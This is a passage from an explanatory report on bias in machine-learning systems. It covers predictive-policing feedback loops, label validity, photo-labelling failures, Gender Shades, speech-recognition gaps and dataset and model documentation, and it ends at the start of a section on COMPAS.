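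Ensign and colleagues proved that if the crime rates differ even slightly, at 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the second neighbourhood eventually approaches 100%, although a fair share would be about 52%. This can take a very long time. By a rough calculation from their model, starting with 100 recorded crimes in each neighbourhood, the officer still goes to the quieter one about 30% of the time after more than a million recorded crimes. The loop was much faster in their simulation with the Oakland data, where the gap in crime rates was larger and old records gradually dropped out. Of the two areas with the most records, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols when the two were compared, but it ended up with all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

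Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can report them regardless of where the police patrol, but in the simulation they did not remove it, even when they counted for half the data. Ensign and colleagues propose dropping some of the crimes that officers discover from the data. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police would drop 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this correction, the simulated patrols settled around the correct shares. However, the correction assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in every area. If officers stop people more readily in one neighbourhood, it may fail.

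All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. Ensign and colleagues write that predictive policing has been "empirically shown" to produce runaway loops, but the work they cite is Lum and Isaac's simulation. No Oakland patrol followed those predictions, because the city's police rejected the software, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports.

Evidence from real use is scarcer, partly because vendors have not released their data. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed predictions that PredPol made for police forces and found that they fell more heavily on Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods. The analysis shows which neighbourhoods the software targeted, but not whether its own predictions had made the targeting worse.

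In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic mix of arrests between officers who followed the algorithm and officers who followed crime analysts' maps. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the algorithm. The result suggests that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but both could have been biased because both relied on police records. Because they shared those records and covered the same areas, the trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. How large the feedback effect is in real policing remains unknown.

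### How to test a label before training

Ordinary data-quality checks will not catch a bad label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity test because it is reliable and well measured. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the right question, whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, but a developer who equates cost with need will answer yes.

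A newer method, described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), is designed to detect the problem from a small sample. It measures how hard it is for a small neural network to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the difficulty differs greatly between groups among people with the same label, this suggests that the label picks out different kinds of people in each group. With only 1,024 patient records, the method found a difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the label was total cost, but no significant difference when it was chronic conditions. However, the researchers already knew the answer in this case, and a label that picks out similar people in both groups may still not measure what the user cares about.

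The more direct test is to compare the label with other evidence. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* gives a procedure mainly for checking existing systems, and the version below is adapted for use before training.

1. Write down the decision that the system will inform, and what the decision-maker would ideally know. For the care programme, this is which patients extra help would benefit. Then write down the exact variable that the model will predict. "Risk" is not an answer, because it leaves open the risk of what.
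2. Trace how a value gets into the records. A medical cost appears only if a patient seeks care and a doctor provides it. At each step, ask whether one group is less likely to get through, and whether the organisation's own past decisions affected the outcome.
3. Find out who has no label. If developers treat patients without a blood sugar test as healthy, the model will overlook people who cannot get to a doctor. One of the playbook's partner organisations trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk.
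4. Find other measures of the same thing, preferably ones that go wrong in different ways. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and laboratory results. Both miss people who never see a doctor, so a survey or a home test would be a useful addition.
5. Sort past cases into bands by the proposed label, and compare the groups on the other measures within each band. In the invented insurer's records, people who cost between $11,000 and $14,000 have four conditions if they are in group A, but five or six if they are in group B. With real data, check that there are enough people in each band to rule out chance.
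6. Apply the real cut-off or number of places to past cases under each candidate label, and count who would be selected from each group. Also record what each label gives up, as the hospital comparison did for cost and illness.
7. If a label fails, try one closer to the ideal, or collect new data. If neither is possible, do not build the system. If a label passes, repeat the fifth step after training with the model's scores in place of the label, because the model can add errors of its own.

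## Collecting data that covers the people the system will meet

Even with a sound label, a model can fail people who rarely appear in its training data. They tend to be rare in the test data too, so the developer may not notice the failures. The best-known failures of this kind come from photo software, though their causes are less certain than most accounts suggest.

### Google Photos

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, labelled pictures automatically so that users could search them by typing a word. In late June Jacky Alciné, a software developer, tweeted a screenshot in which the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas", a comparison with a long racist history. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015). According to an article in the AI Incident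 Database, the first fix did not work, so Google stopped giving any photo the label.

The label was still missing more than two years later. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images, many of them of animals. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words in Google Photos, although it allowed some of its other image systems to detect gorillas.

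*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reports a smaller test with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in 2018, so Google had apparently widened the block. A Google spokesperson said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes did not outweigh the risk of harm. Apple's photo app had the same gap, but Apple declined to comment, so we can only infer that the block was deliberate. Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals at all.

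It is unclear whether Google still blocks these words, and there seems to be no public test of primate searches since 2023. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature based on its Gemini models, which Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* still calls experimental. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* mentions complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, but this could simply be poor search. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* relayed a user's report that both Ask Photos and the older search returned nothing for "cannabis", although "hemp" worked. That suggests Google still blocks some words, but doesn't show whether primate terms are among them.

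### Which causes are documented

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the training data had too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before releasing it. This is the best available evidence about the cause, but both sources are anonymous and neither gave figures.

Yonatan Zunger, who was chief architect of Google's social products in 2015, described the problem differently. In tweets quoted by The Guardian at the time, Zunger mentioned obscured faces and the different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting, and said the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs. Two years later, after leaving Google, Zunger wrote that the training data had included people of all races and colours. Both accounts could be true, because a collection can include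 every group and still have too few people from one. Without the figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much the shortage of photos contributed.

The failure was foreseeable, whatever its cause. In May 2015, the month Google released Google Photos, Flickr was already facing criticism because its software had tagged pictures of Black people as "ape" and "animal". A tester who knew about that could have checked Google Photos for the same mistake. Years later, according to a former employee who spoke to The New York Times, Google's internal tests found that its Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and engineers fixed the problem before customers had the product.

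Much less is known about a similar case at Facebook. In June 2020 the Daily Mail posted a Facebook video of a white man's encounter with a group of Black men, and Facebook's software asked viewers whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that the company apologised, switched off the feature and said it was investigating the cause. Attributing the error to a lack of Black faces in the training data is a guess.

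A case from April 2020 was tested better than the previous one, though its cause is no clearer. Kayser-Bril, in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, describes how the non-profit AlgorithmWatch tested Google's commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun", and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". Many things could explain the difference because these were different photographs. A second experiment used a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand with a thermometer. The service labelled the original "gun", but changed the label to "monocular" after someone put a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand.

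The overlay was the only change, so it must have caused the new label. But one photograph cannot show how often the service mislabels objects in dark-skinned hands as guns. Google replied that the service had mislabelled objects as firearms across a range of skin tones and that it had found no systematic bias. It also adjusted the confidence scores for firearms. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several more images and also thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased.

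Kayser-Bril suggests that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training photos. Researchers have found that image models do pick up on backgrounds in this way, labeling dogs as wolves when there is snow behind them. But the article has no data on Google's training photos, so its explanation is conjecture.

### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 images. In 950 of them, the people belong to a group that is common in the training data, and the model gets 2% of these images wrong. In the other 50, the people belong to a group that is rare in the training data, and the model gets 30% wrong. The model makes 19 errors on the first group and 15 on the second, so the developer can truthfully report an overall error rate of 3.4%, although the smaller group accounts for 44% of the errors and only 5% of the images.

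The average also influences what the developer does next. Halving the larger group's error rate, from 2% to 1%, would lower the overall rate to 2.45%. Cutting the smaller group's rate from 30% to 20% would help those people far more, but would lower the overall rate only to 2.9%. Training has the same weakness because it usually adjusts the model to reduce the average error, and a group that supplies one example in twenty has little effect on that average.

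Reporting results by group would expose this gap, but it can still miss a rare and very offensive mistake. If an app puts a racist label on one in 10,000 photos of Black people, a test with 1,000 such photos has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If users then upload 100 million such photos, the app will make the mistake about 10,000 times. A better test is to run the model on a very large collection of photos of people, sort them by their score for the offensive label, and inspect the highest-scoring ones.

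### Gender Shades

Until 2018, few outsiders had measured such gaps in commercial products. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three services that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They built their own collection of faces because two that researchers commonly used for testing consisted mostly of people with lighter skin (79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other).

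Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, which were public and free to use. To get a range of skin tones and enough women, they chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) that ranked high for the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They recorded each person's sex from names, titles and appearance.

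In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. These are the shares of faces that each product got wrong:

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
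| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Error rates of around 35% are very poor, given that tossing a coin would be wrong half the time. Darker women made up 21.3% of the faces but at least 61% of each product's errors. The Face++ results also show why it matters to break down errors by sex and skin type together. Face++ was slightly better at classifying darker men than lighter men, but its error rates by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, would suggest that it had trouble with darker men.

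The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of faces labelled female or male that were labelled wrongly. The figures are consistent only if each rate is instead the share of faces actually in a group that were labelled wrongly. For example, Microsoft's four rates, weighted by group size, average 6.3%, which matches its overall rate. The paper seems to have swapped the labels for two measures, but this does not change the finding.

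The African portraits might have been worse photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were sharp and consistently lit and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The products still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker women, and Microsoft's made no other errors. The comparison group was small, though, with only about 27 lighter women.

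Under-representation is a likely explanation for the errors, but the test could not confirm it because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that the errors may come from face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that go together with skin colour and were rare in the training data, rather than from skin colour itself.

### The 2018 retest

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, the following February. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test with the same portraits in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies had improved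 fairness without reducing accuracy for everyone else.

The retest also included two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a small face-recognition company, misclassified 22.5%. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the named companies suggests that naming companies publicly leads them to improve, but there were no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows how fast they had been improving without being named.

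The photographs were the same in both years, so the improvement is good evidence that image quality was not the main cause of the original gap. It is less clear how the companies closed the gap. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all stressed the importance of training data, but published too little to separate its effect from that of other changes. The companies did not have the set of portraits, but the paper had described it well enough for them to rebuild it, so they may have improved more on those faces than on others.

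IBM's own test shows how a choice of method can make a product look more accurate. On a replica of the portraits, the company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, a fifth of what Buolamwini and Raji measured. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. In the original study, the software was least confident about darker women, so this rule probably removed many of the hardest cases from that group. Buolamwini and Raji's retest also excluded some cases, since it left out any face that a product failed to detect.

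### Face analysis now

These results are now old, and IBM has left the face-recognition market, but face collections still under-represent people with darker skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of widely used collections on a ten-step scale from lightest to darkest. None of them had a significant share of people in the five darkest steps. That includes FairFace and FACET, which were built for testing fairness but mostly cover the middle of the scale. A model assigned the skin tones and may have misjudged some, but its errors would have to be very large to produce this pattern.

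In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) found that only about 2% of the faces in AffectNet, a large collection used to train software to recognise facial expressions, had dark skin. When they tested a model on it, the model's accuracy differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin-tone groups. They also compared two ways of measuring skin tone from a photograph and concluded that the more common one may miss gaps that affect people with darker skin. A developer can therefore miss a gap because the measurement puts people in the wrong groups.

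Age estimation, which websites use to keep children out of services they are too young for, is currently the most closely tested commercial use. *Part D* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, conducted for the Australian government, concluded that performance was becoming more consistent across groups but that Indigenous people were still under-represented. The trial's final report said there was no significant evidence that errors differed systematically by skin tone. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that The Guardian then analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background.

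Both findings could be true. People with the same skin tone can belong to different ethnic groups, so a test by skin tone can hide a problem with, say, south-east Asian faces. However, according to a passage from the trial's reporting that Biometric Update also quotes, there were more false positives for users with darker skin, which is hard to reconcile with the final report's reassurance.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation products continuously and publishes results by age, sex, race and region of birth, so a buyer can look up the results for a particular version. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the newest product from Innovatrics had reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years by May 2026. An error of three years is still large when the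 purpose is to tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

Results for one task do not carry over to another. A product that guesses age or gender equally well for everyone may still make more false matches for some groups when police use face recognition to identify suspects.

### Speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) is the study mentioned earlier that found nearly twice the error rate for Black speakers. The researchers ran 19.8 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the two groups by age and gender. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says 20 words and the transcript gets four wrong and leaves out three, the rate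 is 35%.

All five systems did worse for Black speakers, either because they lacked examples of the grammar and vocabulary of African American English or because they lacked examples of how its speakers pronounce words. To find out which, Koenecke and colleagues compared short, identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap was just as large, which suggests the cause was pronunciation, rhythm and other features of sound. A developer who responded by adding more written African American English to the training data would have missed most of the problem. The researchers recommended collecting more varied recordings.

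The white speakers were all from California and the Black speakers were from other parts of the country, so regional accents could account for some of the gap, as could differences between the recordings. The companies have also replaced or updated their systems since then, so the figures don't measure the gap in current products. An organisation that wants to use speech recognition for job interviews or medical notes should repeat the test on the current version, with recordings of the kinds of speakers and rooms the system will encounter.

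### Why balanced data is not enough

If Google had trained its app on equal numbers of Black and white people, and the app had then mistaken white people for dogs exactly as often as it mistook Black people for gorillas, the harm would still have been unequal. Labelling a Black person a gorilla repeats a racist insult, while labelling a white person a dog is merely silly. A model can't learn this difference from any collection of labelled photographs, so the developer has to supply it.

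One way to do so is to adjust the threshold for applying a label. If a correct "gorilla" label is worth one unit to the user, and putting that label on a person does 10,000 units of harm, the app should apply it only when it is more than 99.99% likely to be correct. Few models can estimate probabilities that precisely, least of all for people who were rare in their training data, so blocking the label altogether is defensible. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, told The New York Times that she supported removing it "at least for a while".

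Blocking the label entirely is more reliable than allowing it only when the model also has high confidence that there is no person in the picture. The software originally failed to recognise two people as people, so that check might fail on the same photographs. However, a block hides the fault without fixing it, and outsiders can no longer tell whether the software has improved.

A collection can also have equal numbers of pictures of each group but show the groups in different settings. If half the people have dark skin but appear mainly in scenes of violence, the model can still learn to associate dark skin with violence. In a statement to AlgorithmWatch for *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Google acknowledged more generally that an accurate model may learn or even amplify biases in its data. A collection can be balanced on each characteristic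 separately but not in combination. For example, if it has 500 men and 500 women, and 500 of these people have darker skin and 500 lighter, every darker-skinned person could still be a man.

Cameras cause some of these failures. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and an underexposed face may lack the detail that software needs. More photographs from the same camera would have the same defect. HP sold webcams whose face-tracking software could not detect some people with dark skin. The developer of a product with its own camera should collect test images with that camera, in the lighting customers will have, and may need to change the exposure rather than the model.

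The list of possible labels also limits what more data can fix. Gender classifiers usually have only two labels. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 test by Scheuerman and colleagues in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. Adding photographs of non-binary people to the training data would not help, because neither label is correct for them. The developer has to change the labels, ask users their gender instead, or drop the feature.

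### How much to collect, and from whom

A test can measure a group's error rate precisely only if it includes enough people from that group. With 50 images and 15 errors, the measured error rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. With 1,000 images and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 27% to 33%. Even a perfect score is weak evidence when the group is small. The three products tested in Gender Shades made no errors on the roughly 27 lighter-skinned South African women, but their true error rates could still be around 10%. A test set therefore needs enough people from every group, including combinations such as darker-skinned women, rather than the same mix as the population. The developer can weight the results afterwards to estimate the overall error rate.

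Pressure to fill such gaps quickly has led companies to mistreat the people missing from their data. In 2019 Google wanted more dark-skinned faces to improve face recognition on Android phones, and its contractors targeted homeless people and students for face scans, according to reports cited by The New York Times. Google executives called this "very disturbing". IBM responded to Gender Shades partly by building a collection, Diversity in Faces, from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to that use. Recruiting and paying volunteers is slower, but they can consent to a specific purpose and state their own race and gender instead of leaving an annotator to guess.

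## Documenting datasets and models

The people who collect a dataset usually know who is missing from it and how they labelled it, but someone who downloads it years later to train a face-recognition model won't know either unless the collectors wrote it down. Researchers, many of them at Google and Microsoft, have proposed passing this knowledge on in a datasheet for each dataset and a model card for each trained model.

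### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics and applied it to datasets, which had no equivalent. Every electronic component, even a simple capacitor, comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because two capacitors that look the same on a circuit diagram can behave differently in a real device, and a small difference can upset the whole system.

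The analogy with electronics datasheets is imperfect. International standards specify how manufacturers must test electronic components, so figures from different datasheets can be compared. Datasets have no such standards, and much of a dataset's datasheet is its creators' own account of what they did.

The final version, published in 2021, has about 50 questions in seven groups. The table gives a shortened example from each.

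| Group | Sample question | Why a user needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset? | Data that suit one purpose may not suit another. |
| Composition | Which groups of people does it identify, and how large is each? | A model may fail people who are rare in its data. |
| Collection | Did the people in it consent? | Using the data may wrong them or break the law. |
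| Cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? | Without it, nobody can check what cleaning removed. |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | The creators may know of risks that a newcomer would miss. |
| Distribution | Who outside the organisation will get it, and under what licence? | The licence may forbid the planned product. |
| Maintenance | Will anyone correct errors, and how will users hear of it? | A model may still rely on data that the creators have since corrected. |

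Dataset creators should read most of a datasheet's questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers because they want creators to stop and think. They tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, the researchers also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about facts, such as how the creators obtained consent.

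### Model cards

A model card is a document of one or two pages that describes how a trained model behaves. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, which has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. In the results section, developers report performance for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. A card for the Microsoft product tested in Gender Shades, for instance, would have had to include its error rate for darker-skinned women as well as the much lower overall rate.

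A buyer can learn from a datasheet that a dataset contains few dark-skinned women, but needs test results, such as those in a model card, to learn whether a model trained on it makes more mistakes with them. Developers may train hundreds of models on one dataset, and each model needs its own card. Model cards include less about training data than datasheets do. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may keep its data secret, and in that case ask only for basic details, such as the mix of groups in the data.

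"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. The first is for a smile detector trained on photographs of celebrities. When the detector labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong unusually often. The card also warns against using the model to detect emotions and states that the tests did not cover race or skin type. The second card is for Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Its first version performed poorly on test sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed much more evenly across the terms tested. A user with a card for the wrong version would be badly misinformed, so developers need to update the card with every release.

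Bender and Friedman's data statements are another format, used for language data. They can record details such as the native language of the people who labelled the text. Dataset nutrition labels are shorter summaries, modelled on food labels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists these among five formats and notes that the field still has no standard.

### A datasheet for a collection of faces

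Labeled Faces in the Wild is a collection of news photographs that researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts, released in 2007 for work on face recognition. A January 2020 draft of Gebru and colleagues' paper includes a datasheet for the collection, compiled from public sources, but the final version does not.

Suppose a company wants to use the collection to train and test a system that unlocks office doors when it recognises a member of staff. These are the decisive lines:

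| Question | Answer, shortened |
|---|---|
| What does it contain? | 13,233 images of 5,749 people in online news; 4,069 of them appear only once |
| Which groups does it identify? | 83.5% White, 8.47% Black, 8.03% Asian; 77.5% male, 22.5% female |
| How did the creators select the faces? | A face detector found them, and it may make more errors for some groups |
| Did the people consent? | No; the photographs were already public |
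| Could its composition lead to unfair treatment? | Minimal risk of harm, because the data were already public |
| Are there tasks to avoid? | High-stakes ones, such as law enforcement |

Because of the second answer, the company should not install the system until it has tested it on other people. The datasheet does not give the number of Black women, but if women are as common among the Black people in the collection as in the rest of it, there are about 110. Testing whether the system recognises someone takes at least two photographs of that person, and only 29% of the people have two or more, which leaves about 32 Black women. Even if the system recognised all of them, its true error rate for Black women could still be around 9%, so the company cannot tell from this collection whether the doors will open for all its staff. If the customer were a police force, the last answer would be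 enough to rule the collection out.

The fifth answer is wrong because it is about privacy, while the question is about unfair treatment of groups. The datasheet's closing comments mention that most of the people are white and male, but a reader who looked only at the section on uses would be reassured. "Datasheets for Datasets", the paper that introduced datasheets, makes this mistake in its own example, so a product team with a deadline could certainly make it too.

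Even a perfect datasheet would not reveal some failures. It cannot give the system's error rates, because these also depend on the training method, the threshold and the camera used. A datasheet for Google's training photographs might have shown that they included too few Black people, but it would not have let readers predict the "gorillas" label.

A poorly chosen label can also appear in a datasheet without looking like a problem, as cost probably would have in the care-management case.

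A good description of a whole dataset can also hide a weak part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a dataset that covers four countries and has otherwise exemplary documentation. Agreement on the labels for the Kenyan part was little better than chance (0.13, where 1 is perfect).

### Whether documentation changes what engineers do

The most direct test of datasheets is an experiment in Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers 171 photographs and a brief from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted to use face recognition to spot repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd chose the photographs so that 89% appeared to show white people and 71% appeared to show men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet.

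The engineers spent about 25 minutes planning their approach and thinking aloud. Boyd then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. Engineers who had a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and relied heavily on it to understand them.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The datasheet stated that the source of the photographs was mostly white and male, so the experiment shows what an unusually frank datasheet can do. The participants were volunteers, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias was on many people's minds. The participants also didn't build anything, so the experiment cannot show whether the engineers who noticed a problem would have fixed it.

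In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) tested whether model cards increase downloads. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and compared downloads with those of similar models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, with no significant change in the comparison group. The cards made no clear difference for the other 26, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. More downloads would show only that cards attract users, not that users choose fairer models.

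There seems to be no published study of whether a datasheet or model card has reduced a disparity in a product that people use.

### How complete published cards are

According to Liang and colleagues, 43% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card in October 2022, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reported that 67% of about two million models had one. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words.

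The model cards were weakest in the sections that matter most for bias. Of the 32,111 that Liang and colleagues analysed, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Cards that reported results tended to give overall figures rather than results by group. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, but fewer than half of them had an evaluation section.

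*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 cards, and uses to avoid in about 60. The sample was small and the method was different, so these figures are not closely comparable with the earlier ones and are weak evidence of rapid progress.

Studies of dataset cards also seem to conflict. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) reports that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face had completed all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But it identified sections by their titles, and a section with the right title may contain very little. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) looked at the contents of 321 cards and found that more than half of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of them. Only 18% of the cards recorded who had produced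 the source data, which readers need to know to work out who might be missing from it. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that very few of the datasets it examined on four websites had more than half of the recommended information.

Researchers usually document their datasets when they are required to. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made machine-readable descriptions mandatory for new datasets in 2025. *Croissant Baker* (2026) found one for 426 of that year's 497 dataset papers (85.7%), and nearly all the rest had no public link to a dataset. These descriptions make data easier to find and load, but a complete description can still be of a very unbalanced dataset.

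### What the largest developers disclose

Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information about their main model. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall is due to a harder test, in which only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and to a partly different set of companies. But some companies had also stopped publishing facts they used to disclose.

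Of the 100 items, 34 cover what goes into a model, including its training data and computing power. Companies disclosed an average of 9.2 of these. Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at most three each. IBM disclosed all 34, so full disclosure is possible. Even that does not amount to a full datasheet, because the index has items for the languages and subject areas the training data cover, but none for the groups of people who appear in them.

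Those scores are for models that were current in May 2025, and there seems to be no equally detailed count for newer ones. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what 13 providers publish about the effects of their models after release, including how people use them and what goes wrong. It concludes that companies increasingly share information in private and that progress on public disclosure is uneven. A hospital or employer building on one of these models will usually have to run its own tests of how the model performs for different demographic groups.

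### Objections and replies

Gebru and colleagues concede that documentation can create legal risks, for example by revealing a company's secrets. It also takes time, but the writing is quick. Liang and colleagues needed an average of 40 minutes per card, although they only had to gather existing information. Measuring errors by group takes far more work, but a developer has to do that anyway to find out whether the product works, so it hardly counts as part of documentation.

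Critics also complain that developers fill in the forms with boilerplate. Liang and colleagues quote one card's warning that its model "may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model", an older language model on which it was based. The warning names no group and gives no number, so readers can't act on it. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) objects that even the stricter conference rules mainly call for a description of the data, and proposes measuring the data's quality as well. A simpler remedy is to ask questions that require a number, such as how many Black women are in the test set.

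Automation does not solve this problem. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found that machine-generated inventories for 97,940 models averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. The software collects what developers have published, so it can't supply results for tests that nobody ran.

Developers should have some idea of a dataset's composition, even when it is too big to document fully. They train many models on billions of images and pages from the web and cannot ask everyone in them for their race or their consent, which is a good reason to leave some questions unanswered. But they can estimate a group's share to within about one percentage point from a random sample of 10,000 photographs, whether the whole collection has a million photographs or ten billion. Annotators would have to judge skin tone or gender by eye, which adds some error,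 but a rough estimate would still be much more useful than no estimate.

Documentation can also come too late. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) argues that it is more important to consider ethical questions before building a system, when developers can still decide not to build it. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) observes that people mostly write datasheets for existing data. Gebru and colleagues' advice to read the datasheet questions before collecting data addresses this problem, but only for teams that follow it.

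The most serious objection is that disclosure may have no consequences. A company can admit in a model card that it never tested its model on dark-skinned people and still sell the model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they also recommend outside audits. One response is for organisations to make documentation a condition of use, whether or not the law requires it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an organisation should not admit a training dataset to its internal registry without a datasheet.

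That rule guarantees that a datasheet exists, but a team could satisfy it with the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild and launch anyway. A better rule would make the launch depend on what the datasheet says. The company with the office doors could commit in advance to not launching until it has tested the system on at least 300 people from every group among its staff, including combinations such as Black women, and give someone outside the product team the power to block the launch. If the system made no errors on the 300 people from a group, its true error rate for that group would probably be below 1%.

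## Measuring errors by group and choosing a fairness criterion

A launch rule based on results by group must specify which results to compare. The choice is fairly easy for a system that controls an office door, but a system that predicts people's behavior can treat two groups alike on one measure and very differently on another. The best-known example is COMPAS, which American courts use to score the risk of reoffending.

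### The dispute over COMPAS

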